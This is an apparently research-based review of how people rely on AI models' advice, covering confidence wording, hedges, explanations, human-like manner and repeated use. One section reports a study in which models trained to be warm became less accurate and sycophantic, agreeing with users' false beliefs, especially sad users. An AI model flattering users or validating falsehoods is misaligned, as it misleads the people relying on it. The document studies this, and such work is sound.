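| Readers, ordinary explanation | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Readers, wording matched to model confidence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

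With ordinary explanations, readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated them fairly well. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy, perhaps partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered 85 per cent of a large sample of trivia questions but only 63 per cent of those in the experiment, so someone who had learned that it was usually right would have overestimated its accuracy here. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling which answers were wrong.

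Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The long explanations typically had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest had about nine and gave no reasons. The AUC, which measures how well people told correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest, a difference that could be due to chance. People seem to have treated length as evidence that an answer was correct.

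The researchers estimated the effect of matching the wording to model confidence by keeping only the ratings in which the two happened to match. They chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" using the same data, which probably overstates the result, although other cut-offs also tended to help. According to UC Irvine's (2025) announcement of the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers thinks developers could train assistants to give explanations that let users gauge uncertainty.

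But matched wording did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They knew too little about the subjects to correct an answer they doubted. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. A warning is more useful to a pharmacist with a drug guide, who can look up the answer.

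A stated percentage can also make people too sure of themselves. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment in which people answered ten questions before and after seeing a language model's answers and its confidence in them. Their accuracy rose from 62.4 to 69.9 per cent, but their confidence rose from 68.5 to 84.5 per cent, so the gap between the two more than doubled.

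### "I'm not sure, but..."

Expressions of doubt can reduce over-reliance, and their exact wording matters. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this in September 2023 with 404 people in the US. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could search the internet. Three groups also saw answers from Copilot in Bing, Microsoft's search engine with a language model, and half of these answers were wrong. One of these groups saw the answers unchanged. For the other two, the researchers added a hedge to a random half of the answers, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and in an impersonal form for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

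First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9 to 74.8 per cent and raised accuracy from 63.9 to 72.8 per cent. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects (77.6 per cent agreement and 67.9 per cent accuracy), which were not statistically significant. People without AI were right 74.2 per cent of the time, so first-person hedges only restored accuracy to roughly what it would have been without the AI, which was wrong half the time.

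An exploratory analysis separated the questions that the AI had answered correctly from those it had not.

| Participants' accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
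| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges contained no information about which answers were wrong. They could still help by making people check. In the group that saw first-person hedges, people reported relying on their own internet search for 34.1 per cent of hedged answers and 23.0 per cent of unhedged ones. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, this group also did better than people whose AI never hedged. Seeing some hedges may have reminded them that any answer could be wrong.

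The impersonal group did no better when the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge. They were also more likely than participants who saw first-person hedges to attribute the doubt to the question or to conflicting information, and less likely to blame the AI. People who think the problem lies with one question have less reason to doubt the next answer.

Newer experiments have shown users where an answer is uncertain. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw either a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red highlighting on uncertain words.

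Highlighting words increased agreement with the AI, while the diagram led people to check less for themselves, such as by searching the internet or opening links. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. People may have assumed that words without red highlighting were correct. But a word's probability is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. If a model is equally likely to write "drug" or "medicine", each word may have a probability near 50 per cent even when the fact is certain. Each display also used a different method of estimating uncertainty, so the results may not be due to the level of detail alone.

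*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises another experiment, in which 400 participants solved logic problems and estimated quantities in pictures. The experiment tested a constant disclaimer, highlights on uncertain words, and advice that implied its answer without stating it. Each method reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but participants generally did not get better at following right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

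### Accuracy, tone and disclaimers in medical advice

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) studied tone and disclaimers together. In August 2025, 115 people, mostly from Germany, the UK and Switzerland, rated 15 short chatbot conversations about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child with a high fever. The researchers instructed Genspark, an AI service, to write the conversations. They judged the advice to be accurate in ten conversations and inaccurate in five, but no clinician checked these labels.

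Accuracy had by far the clearest relationship with trust. People rated inaccurate advice about two points lower on a seven-point scale, but many still missed errors. When the chatbot attributed a headache with disturbed vision to "probably just eye strain or dehydration", 35.7 per cent of people considered this accurate, compared with 11.3 per cent for inaccurate advice about heartburn.

Tone made little difference to how confident people thought a reply sounded. Accurate replies averaged 5.4 out of 7 when the researchers had labelled the wording confident and 5.3 when they had labelled it tentative. Inaccurate replies averaged 4.0 and 4.1 respectively, so people may have rated a reply as less confident because they disagreed with it. The labels may also have been poor, since the researchers classed the "probably just eye strain" reply as tentative although it reads as reassurance.

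Disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. The share who said they would ranged from 50.4 to 88.7 per cent across replies with a disclaimer, and the range was similarly wide across replies without one. The 88.7 per cent figure was for a reply that told the user to ignore heartburn because it was never dangerous, then added that this was no substitute for professional advice. More than three-quarters of people considered that advice inaccurate, so they may have wanted a second opinion even without the disclaimer.

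The study can't separate the effects of the three factors, because the 15 conversations did not include every combination of them for each health problem. Participants also all saw the conversations in the same order, and they reported what they would do, which may differ from how they would act with real chest pain. The result is therefore weak evidence against Kim's finding, which came from adding hedges at random to otherwise identical answers.

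### Explanations and sources

An explanation helps most when it is easier to check than the answer itself. If an assistant advises against a drug because the patient's kidney test on Tuesday was abnormal, a doctor can check the record. If the reason given is that the drug can build up in older patients, that may be true without showing that this patient should avoid it. To judge that, the doctor needs to know enough to have answered the question herself. A plausible general reason can therefore make a wrong answer more convincing without making the error easier to find.

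A 2021 study of earlier AI systems by Bansal and colleagues, as summarised by Poelitz and colleagues, found that explanations could make people accept more recommendations but did not improve the joint performance of person and AI beyond what a confidence estimate alone achieved. *Why Humans and AI Assistants Need Relationship Advice*, an overview from Smith School of Business in Canada, mentions two suggested reasons: people trust an answer more simply because it comes with an explanation, and the explanation anchors them to that answer.

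*Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, a 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues, tested how features of a language model's reply affect reliance. In an experiment with 308 people, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the reply provided sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. A model that writes more coherent explanations will contradict itself less often, so its wrong answers may become harder to spot even as they become rarer.

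Sources protect people only if they read them. In the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants who saw AI answers opened a link on about a third of the questions, but on about two-thirds they said they had based their answer on their own reading of the linked sources. One participant assumed the AI was right whenever a link's title gave the same answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which references increased trust even when they gave weak support. A reference, like a long explanation, can therefore increase a reader's confidence without being checked.

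### Whether constant hedging makes warnings useless

One objection to hedging is that if an assistant hedges everything, people will learn to ignore its warnings or distrust its right answers. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and a doctor checks only the answers with a warning.

| Where the assistant puts warnings | Answers she checks | Errors she finds | Checks per error | Errors she misses |
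|---|---|---|---|---|
| On every answer | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| On 150 answers chosen at random | 150 | 15 | 10 | 85 |
| On 60 wrong answers and 90 right ones | 150 | 60 | 2.5 | 40 |

A warning on every answer doesn't help her choose which ones to check. At three minutes per check, she would need 50 hours to check everything, so she would probably ignore most of the warnings. Putting warnings mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong reduces the checking time per error found from 30 minutes to 7.5. But 40 wrong answers would still have no warning, and she may check these less carefully because she has come to expect a warning when an answer is wrong.

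The results from 2023 partly support the objection. The randomly placed hedges helped overall, but the AI was wrong half the time, so almost any extra caution was worthwhile. In the first-person group, people did 3 points worse when a right answer was hedged than when it wasn't, and about 8 points better when a wrong answer was hedged. If the differences stayed the same for an assistant that was right 90 per cent of the time, a random first-person hedge would lower accuracy by about 2 points and an impersonal one by about 9. These are rough calculations from an exploratory analysis, and the first-person difference for right answers could be due to chance. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system.

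The puzzle study directly compared hedges that matched the AI's errors with hedges that did not. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recordings of the puzzle and asked them to judge the AI's moves from the human partner's position. When people had the AI's original messages but no view of the board, they accepted 78 per cent of wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to each message, and an expression of doubt to messages about moves they knew were wrong. Acceptance of wrong moves fell to 36 per cent, while people still accepted 74 per cent of right ones.

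A real assistant does not have that knowledge when it decides where to express doubt. When the researchers placed doubts according to the model's own uncertainty, which identified errors only slightly better than chance (an AUC of about 0.55), people deferred to the doubts without making better decisions. The researchers concluded that such hedges can do more harm than good. The precise description is easier to provide, because the AI only has to report which piece it chose, and the person can compare that with the piece they meant.

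Warnings can therefore be too common or too poorly aimed to help, but that does not justify removing them from answers that are actually doubtful. These experiments were too short to test whether people learn to ignore frequent hedges. Poelitz and colleagues cite research by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI's observed accuracy affected acceptance more than its stated confidence did. A doctor who has seen many hedged answers turn out to be right may therefore start to ignore the hedges, as operators ignore an alarm that is usually false.

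## What a human-like manner changes

Two assistants can recommend the same dose to a nurse with the same certainty and still seem very different. One displays "40 mg every 12 hours, after checking kidney function". The other tells her in a friendly voice that it knows how busy the shift is, and that it would go with 40 mg every 12 hours once she has checked the patient's kidneys. The features that make the second assistant seem like a person are called *human-like cues*. They encourage *anthropomorphism*, which means attributing human characteristics to something that isn't human.

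A developer can add or remove most of these cues separately.

| Cue | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-taking | All the information appears on one page | The assistant answers a question and waits for the next |
| First-person speech | "The recommended dose is 40 mg" | "I'd recommend 40 mg" |
| Name or persona | "Dosing support" | "Maya, your pharmacy colleague" |
| Warmth | "Check kidney function" | "Good thinking. Let's check the kidneys too" |
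| Voice | Text on a screen | Speech |

The cues may have different effects. Turn-taking lets the nurse ask about something that a fixed page leaves out, but she learns nothing about the dose from the assistant's name. An experiment that compares a plain screen with a talking character called Maya can show that Maya made a difference, but not which cue was responsible.

### Three ways that manner can affect a decision

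Human-like cues might make people follow advice more readily or check it less, and training a model to be personable might make it less accurate. Each would affect joint accuracy, a·r + (1 − a)·s, differently. People who follow advice more readily accept more of both the right and the wrong advice, so *r* rises and *s* falls. Less checking mainly lowers *s*, and a less accurate model lowers *a*.

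Following advice more readily can increase the number of correct decisions, but it can also increase the total harm from errors. Suppose the hypothetical pharmacist from earlier gets a friendlier assistant that is still right about 900 of 1,000 prescriptions. Her accuracy rises from 95 to 98 per cent on those 900 and falls from 25 to 15 per cent on the other 100. She now makes 897 correct decisions instead of 880. But if an error on a prescription the assistant gets wrong does ten units of harm and any other error does one, the total harm rises from 795 to 868 units.

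Now suppose that the friendlier manner doesn't change her behaviour, so *r* and *s* keep their original values, but that the assistant is right about only 830 prescriptions. She then makes about 831 correct decisions. That is about 41 more than the 790 she made working alone, so she has lost more than half of the benefit of using an assistant.

### When an adviser becomes less reliable

The best-known evidence that people are slower to lose trust in a human-like adviser predates today's assistants. *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reported three experiments in which people received advice from a computer, an avatar (a computer-generated character) or a human. As the advice gradually became less reliable, trust fell less when the adviser was more human-like, which the researchers called *trust resilience*. Greater uncertainty strengthened the effect. One possible explanation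 is that people expect humans to make mistakes and forgive them, but expect a machine to work properly.

When de Visser and colleagues had the advisers try to repair trust in human-like ways, the differences between the advisers largely disappeared. A plain computer that responds to its errors as a person might can therefore keep people's trust about as well as an avatar.

Whether trust resilience is useful depends on why the assistant made a mistake. If a good assistant makes one unusual error, a doctor who abandons it loses the benefit of its later answers. But if an update has made the assistant worse, she needs to notice. Suppose its accuracy falls from 95 to 80 per cent, and one doctor starts checking its answers after the first 20 and another after the first 60. The slower doctor receives about eight more wrong answers before she starts checking.

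*Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl, 2024) reports a later experiment that found little evidence of trust resilience with a human, robot, smart speaker or computer as the adviser, although trust declined differently for each. Sixty participants guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. They guessed alone, saw an adviser's recommendation, rated their trust and then made a final choice. The reliability of the recommendations fell from 100 per cent to 67.5, then 50 and finally zero.

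The replication used a vocabulary task and only 60 people, so it doesn't disprove the original result. Each participant also met all four advisers and could compare them directly, which a doctor with one assistant cannot do. Still, the replication is a reason for hospitals to test for trust resilience in a new system rather than assume their staff will show it.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two experiments that simulated life-or-death decisions based on ambiguous information. A robot, either physically present or on a screen, gave its opinion after each participant's first choice. Its recommendations were random, and it had introduced itself as fallible, but participants still often changed their minds when it disagreed. Human-like social behaviour increased trust modestly, largely regardless of how human the robot looked.

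People in this experiment had a strong tendency to defer to random advice from robots of every kind, and a human-like manner seems to have increased it slightly. Removing the human-like behaviour would therefore have left most of the problem in place.

### Why trust ratings can mislead

Many studies of human-like cues ask people how much they trust a system, which is easier than observing whether they follow wrong advice. The two measures can give opposite results. In an experiment by Lee and Nass, which *Mobile Health Interventions* describes, undergraduates learned the opinions of up to four fictional participants. The opinions appeared in a text box, beside a stick figure or with a fully animated character. Students rated the animated character the most trustworthy and competent, but they conformed most to the opinions in the text box. The same review describes a study in which people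 rated an adviser more highly the more human it looked, and reports that some studies have found no effect.

A human-like appearance can also make people uneasy without making them harder to mislead. The thesis *Do not fear your robot overlords* describes two experiments in which people watched a video of a crime and then read a witness statement that contained false information. The statement had supposedly been prepared by a robot that looked human, mechanical or somewhere in between. The robot's appearance did not change how far the false information misled people, although earlier research had found that robots that look almost human cause unease and mistrust. This was true even when the experimenter drew people's attention to how much they trusted the robot.

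*Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* gives a reason to expect results like these. Its theory predicts that people will rate a realistic humanoid robot as more trustworthy than a picture of a robotic camera eye, but will use advice from both equally well. A face contains no information about when the advice will be wrong. By the same reasoning, an assistant's name should not affect a doctor's accuracy, but a message such as "this drug is outside the data I was tested on" could.

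The theory convincingly explains why a face can't help people tell right advice from wrong. It is a weaker reason to think a face is harmless, because a face that carries no information about the advice could still make people accept more of it, right or wrong. The experiments with false witness statements are better evidence on whether a face does harm, at least for a robot's appearance.

The effects are inconsistent across studies. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, identified five studies of human-like qualities, with an average of 197 participants. A mismatch between an assistant's voice and its appearance did not affect trusting behaviour. Human-like explanations produced no more trust than other explanations. Describing a system as human-like affected whether people accepted its advice, but only after the researchers adjusted for how competent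 people thought it was. In the one study of long-term use, people who saw their voice assistant as more human also considered it more honest. Human-likeness may create trust, but people who trust an assistant may also come to see it as more human.

The same review reports that warmth produced more trust than competence when a chatbot seemed human, but the reverse was true when it seemed mechanical. A friendly greeting might therefore suit an assistant called "Maya" but make one called "Dosing support" seem less serious. A persona can also appeal to some users more than others. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites research in which people trusted agents more when the agents had personalities, values and ways of working similar to their own.

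After an assistant makes an error, people's reported trust in it can also fall more than their reliance on it. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies and found that a fall in reported trust did not reliably produce an equal fall in reliance. Only one of the six, a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately exposed people to AI errors, and in it reliance fell less than trust did. If a hospital surveys its staff after an incident, they may therefore say they are wary of the assistant but still follow most of its advice.

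Trust still matters, because people who distrust an assistant may never open it. But a trust rating can't show whether a user will notice a wrong dose.

### Conversation about an AI's advice

Conversation might help people check advice, because they can ask about anything they doubt. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people recruited online. XAI, or explainable AI, is a set of methods for showing why a system produced its output. Each participant judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using 11 facts about each, such as income and loan amount. They first decided alone, then saw an AI's prediction and could change their answer. The predictions were right 70 per cent of the time.

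One group saw only the predictions. The other four could also explore explanations, for example by asking which facts had mattered most or what small change to the application would have reversed the prediction. They did so in different ways:

- on a dashboard, with a tab for each kind of explanation;
- in a scripted chat, where they chose questions from buttons and menus;
- in a guided version of that chat, which directed them to the facts they had used in their own first decision;
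- in a chat run by GPT-4, where they could type any question.

The table gives each group's average results, including relative AI reliance (how often people accepted right advice after starting with a wrong answer) and relative self-reliance (how often they kept a right answer when the advice was wrong).

| Group | Accuracy | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
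| Prediction only | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 min |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 min |
| Guided chat | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 min |

The groups did not differ statistically significantly in accuracy, and every group did worse on average than the AI alone. But explanations of any kind made people much more likely to give up a right answer. The largest drop, from 57 to 29 per cent, occurred with the dashboard, which had none of the human-like cues. The explanations may therefore have caused more over-reliance than the conversation did.

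The comparison between the dashboard and the scripted chat comes closest to isolating turn-taking, because both offered the same five kinds of explanation. Self-reliance was slightly lower with the scripted chat, but the difference was not significant. Only the GPT-4 chat was significantly worse than the dashboard. GPT-4 answered freely and wrote its own account of each explanation, so the content changed along with the manner. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a more human-like conversation from that of more persuasive text. He and colleagues also added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up to their preregistered plan, which makes the result more tentative.

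People who used the GPT-4 chat took nearly three times as long as those who saw only the predictions, but they resisted the fewest wrong predictions. They spent some of that time waiting, because each decision required an average of 13 calls to the model. Even so, the result suggests that discussing advice at length is a poor substitute for checking it. Every explanation described the reasoning of the same AI that had made the prediction, so to check the prediction independently, people would have had to go back to the applicant's details and weigh them for themselves.

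People in the GPT-4 group also understood the AI less well by one measure. He et al. compared the three facts that each participant considered most important with the facts that had most influenced the AI. The match was significantly worse in the GPT-4 group than in the other three groups with explanations. The researchers suggest that the cause may be an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people feel they understand something better than they do. This is plausible because a fluent paragraph is easier to follow than a chart, but the experiment did not test it directly.

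The paper's statistical tests found no significant difference in understanding or trust between people who used the conversational interface and those who used the dashboard, although its abstract claims that the conversational interface improved both. Samu and colleagues, whose review of AI as teammate or tool includes this experiment, also describe the conversational explanations as raising trust. The GPT-4 group followed wrong advice the most, but reported slightly less trust in the AI on average than the dashboard group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

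The self-reliance scores are imprecise, so the direction of the result is clearer than its size. If the AI was wrong about three applicants in ten, and the measure counts only cases in which the person started with the right answer, one or two decisions could determine a participant's score.

### What happens to a model trained to be warm

Developers who want a friendlier assistant usually change the model as well as the interface. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how this affects the answers by training five 2024 models to be warmer: GPT-4o, two versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral-Small and Qwen 2.5.

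The training material came from 3,667 ChatGPT replies in 1,617 real conversations. The researchers told GPT-4o to rewrite each reply to sound warmer without changing its meaning or facts. The new versions had more empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings. The researchers then trained each model on these replies, which made it more likely to write in a similar way. They compared each model before training and after two passes through the material.

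The tests covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical exam questions. Before the training, error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent, depending on the model and the test. After the training, error rates were higher on every test.

| Test | Average increase in error rate |
|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
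| General knowledge | 4.9 points |

After adjustment for differences between tests and models, error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The average relative increase was about 60 per cent. The paper's abstract gives larger increases, of 10 to 30 points, but these averages are all below 10, so the abstract is probably describing particular models and conditions.

The Oxford Internet Institute's web page about the study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives a medical example. Most models will confirm that coughing does not prevent a heart attack, but a warmer model might call coughing an interesting response and then discuss how it works.

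#### Sad users and false beliefs

The effect depended on what else the user wrote. The researchers added a sentence to each question to express a feeling, a relationship with the model or the importance of the answer. They also tested questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals on the same messages.

| User's message | Additional errors by warm models |
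|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 points |
| Question with admiration for, or deference to, the model | 5.2 points |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 points |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. In an example from the paper, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model explains that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees that it is flat.

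Nurses are more likely to tell an assistant what they think than to tell it that they are sad. An experienced nurse might ask whether a rash is a reaction to an antibiotic because she already suspects that it is. The extra errors that warm models make when users state a false belief are especially harmful because they occur when the user is already wrong, which is when a second opinion is most valuable. The person and the assistant are then wrong on more of the same cases, which lowers the best result they could achieve by choosing between their answers.

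#### Ruling out other explanations

Extra training can damage a model regardless of the style it teaches. To rule this out, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so the extra training alone does not explain the warm models' errors.

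The warm models also did about as well as the originals on broad tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length reduced the increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. A hospital that approved a warm version of a model based on standard benchmark scores could therefore miss the increase in errors.

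The reason warmth reduces accuracy is still uncertain. People who write warmly may also tend to soften unwelcome facts, so a model that imitates their style may learn both habits. Human raters may also have rewarded pleasant answers over correct ones in earlier training. The rewritten replies could also have contained subtle changes of meaning, since the researchers compared only a random sample of 50 with the originals. But training on cold replies, which were rewritten in a similar way, did not cause the same loss of accuracy.

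Many organisations will instruct a model to be friendly rather than retrain it. The researchers tested this approach on three models by adding hidden instructions before the conversation. The losses were smaller and less consistent than with training, but they reached 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama model when users stated false beliefs.

These results show that warmth can make a model less accurate, but not that it must. All five models are now old, and companies may use more careful methods that reward warmth and accuracy together. The researchers suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, but they don't know whether this would preserve both qualities. The study measured only the models' answers, so it can't show whether users would have noticed the warm models' additional errors.

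### The arguments for and against a human-like manner

In a 2025 position paper, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues list human-like language among the features of language models that encourage over-reliance. (Ibrahim also led the warmth study.) Follow-up questions and expressions of empathy can make a system seem more competent and better aligned with the user's interests. Citations, assertive phrasing and a neat structure imitate an expert, so users may mistake good style for reliable knowledge. They may also assume that an assistant is good at nearly everything because it can discuss almost any subject.

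The paper also points out that people draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out, because they expect a cooperative partner to mention anything important. If a pharmacist discusses a drug at length and does not mention an interaction, a doctor can reasonably take that as a sign that there isn't one. She may draw the same conclusion when an assistant doesn't mention one, even though the omission may mean little. This mistake could come more naturally in a human-like conversation than on a search page. Researchers could test this by giving people the same incomplete answer in both forms.

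The position paper relies on earlier research and reports no new experiments. It leaves the effect of emotional attachment on reliance to future research. Its argument that human-like language deserves attention is stronger than the evidence for any particular cue.

There are good reasons to keep assistants conversational. A user can correct an assistant that has misunderstood, as one participant did in Bean and colleagues' kidney stone scenario, or ask why it prefers one drug to another. In the loan experiment, when people's own first answer was wrong and the advice was right, those with the scripted chat accepted the advice 60 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for those who saw only the prediction. No other group with explanations differed significantly from the prediction-only group on this measure. He and colleagues also cite Slack and colleagues' study of TalkToModel, a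 conversational system for explaining predictions. Most participants preferred it and performed better with it.

A human-like manner could reduce under-reliance. In one study, physicians using GPT-4 scored far below the model alone, perhaps partly because they dismissed some of its correct suggestions. A courteous reply helps if it makes a doctor consider an unwelcome diagnosis that she would have dismissed on a risk chart. Whether this benefit outweighs the harm from the additional wrong advice she accepts depends on how often the assistant is right and how serious its errors are.

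Some human-like cues can also make people more careful. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced agreement with a medical assistant more than impersonal hedges did. Saying "I'm certain" might have the opposite effect, so the effect of first-person speech probably depends on what the assistant says.

Some people may discount advice because it comes in a human-like form. Research that Shaw and Nave cite found that people often prefer an algorithm to a person on structured tasks. An analyst who wants a calculation may take a bare number more seriously than the same number from a cheerful, named character. *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, a thesis that used videos of agents, found that people may base their trust more on how well an agent performs than on how human it looks or behaves. If so, human-like cues should matter most when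 users can't judge performance, as often happens when a doctor doesn't learn for weeks whether a diagnosis was right.

A human-like face or body has little consistent effect on whether people follow advice. Social behaviour has a modest effect in some experiments. In the loan experiment, over-reliance was higher when people conversed freely with a language model, though the cause is unclear. The evidence is strongest that training a model to be warmer can reduce its accuracy, because this was tested in a controlled comparison across five models.

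### From volunteers to critical operations

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, and mistakes had little or no consequence for them. They judged loan applications, guessed foreign words and reacted to imaginary crimes. None of these experiments tested trained staff who used a conversational assistant for real decisions. The claim that a human-like manner leads to worse decisions in an operating theatre or an intelligence agency is therefore an inference.

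A human-like manner could influence experts more or less than it influences other people. Experts know more that could help them spot a wrong answer, and they have a professional reason to look for one. But they also work under time pressure, and may have used the same assistant hundreds of times without trouble. Some treat a machine politely without thinking of it as a person, which Cohen and colleagues call *ethopoeia* and distinguish from anthropomorphism. A surgeon who says "thank you" to an assistant does not necessarily trust it as a colleague, so her politeness is weak evidence of how she will treat its advice.

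Laboratory studies also can't reproduce the risk of high-stakes work. Cohen and colleagues point out that a simulation of combat vehicles can't realistically or ethically make participants feel the danger of a real war. Even a very good simulator study would leave some doubt about how people behave when a life depends on the decision.

### An experiment that would isolate manner

A better test would give trained operators identical advice and change only its manner. Researchers could write the advice in advance for a set of realistic cases, such as prescriptions for hospital pharmacists, and randomly choose which cases receive wrong advice. Every version would contain the same facts, reasons and expressions of doubt, and would be about the same length, because people find longer explanations more convincing. For a fair test of turn-taking, the plain version would have to show on one page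 everything the conversational version could reveal in answer to questions.

The researchers could test all five cues at once by turning each one on or off at random for each pharmacist. About half of the pharmacists would hear a voice, about half would see a name, and so on. Because the cues vary independently, the researchers could estimate the average effect of each from the whole group. Testing whether one cue changes the effect of another, as warmth might change the effect of a human persona, would take many more participants.

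A study must include enough wrong advice to measure whether a human-like cue changes how often people resist it. Suppose pharmacists resist 40 per cent of wrong advice from a plain assistant, and researchers want to detect a fall to 30 per cent when the cue is added. A standard calculation, which assumes that decisions are independent, shows that they need about 350 decisions on wrong advice with the cue and 350 without it for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall at the usual significance level. In practice, some pharmacists are more sceptical than others, so several decisions by one person provide less information than the same number by different people.

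If each pharmacist makes *m* such decisions and the correlation between those decisions is *ρ*, the required number of decisions rises by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With a correlation of 0.1, the experiment would need about 62 pharmacists with the cue and 62 without it if each received wrong advice 12 times. It would need about 140 in each group if each pharmacist received wrong advice only three times, roughly as often as participants in the loan experiment did.

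More wrong advice makes the experiment shorter but less realistic. If the assistant were wrong in 12 of 60 cases, it would be right 80 per cent of the time, and pharmacists might become suspicious. At 95 per cent accuracy, each pharmacist would have to review 240 cases to meet 12 errors. That could take several days, but it would give them time to get used to the assistant, as they would at work.

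The researchers should record which patient records and reference pages each pharmacist opened, as well as the final decisions. These logs would show whether a cue reduced checking or only made people more willing to accept what they had checked. A group who never saw the advice, like the one in the Madrid consultations, would show how many of the same errors pharmacists make alone. The researchers would also have to measure whether the human-like version seemed more human to the pharmacists. *The mind in the machine* criticises earlier experiments for changing a robot's appearance without measuring this. If nobody thought "Maya" was more like a person than "Dosing support", a null result would reveal little about anthropomorphism.

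This design deliberately holds the assistant's accuracy constant, so it leaves out the errors that warmth training adds. Including them would require a second experiment in which pharmacists work with a model's actual answers from before and after the training. Comparing the two experiments would show how much of the harm comes from how people respond to a friendly assistant and how much comes from the assistant's own mistakes.

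## What repeated use does to attention, trust and skill

Most of the experiments described so far observed people for no more than a few hours. A doctor who consults the same assistant every day for a year may gradually check its answers less often, come to trust it too much or too little, and lose some of the skill she would need without it.

### Attention when errors are rare

People have less reason to check a better assistant, as the earlier example of a doctor's checking time showed. In daily use, errors can become so rare that a person hardly ever finds one, as might happen to a hypothetical pharmacist who reviews 50 of an assistant's answers each working day.

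| Assistant's accuracy | Average answers per error | Average time between errors | Chance that 100 answers contain no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | A fifth of a day | Almost zero |
| 99% | 100 | 2 days | 37% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 4 weeks | 90% |

She can find about five errors a day with the 90 per cent assistant, but she may check the 99.9 per cent assistant carefully for a month and find only one. Her own experience also becomes a poor guide to the assistant's quality. An assistant with 99 per cent accuracy is wrong ten times as often as one with 99.9 per cent, yet it would still give 100 faultless answers in a row more than a third of the time.

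Suppose that she catches a smaller share of errors as they become rarer. The shares in this table are also invented.

| Assistant's accuracy | Errors in 10,000 answers | Share she catches | Errors she misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 95% | 50 |
| 99% | 100 | 40% | 60 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 10% | 9 |

When the assistant's accuracy rises from 90 to 99 per cent, she misses slightly more errors, because it makes a tenth as many but the share she misses rises twelvefold, from 5 to 60 per cent. At 99.9 per cent she catches almost none of the errors, but there are so few that she misses only nine. A better assistant can therefore reduce the total harm while making each remaining error more likely to reach a patient, which is a bad trade-off if the remaining errors are the most dangerous ones.

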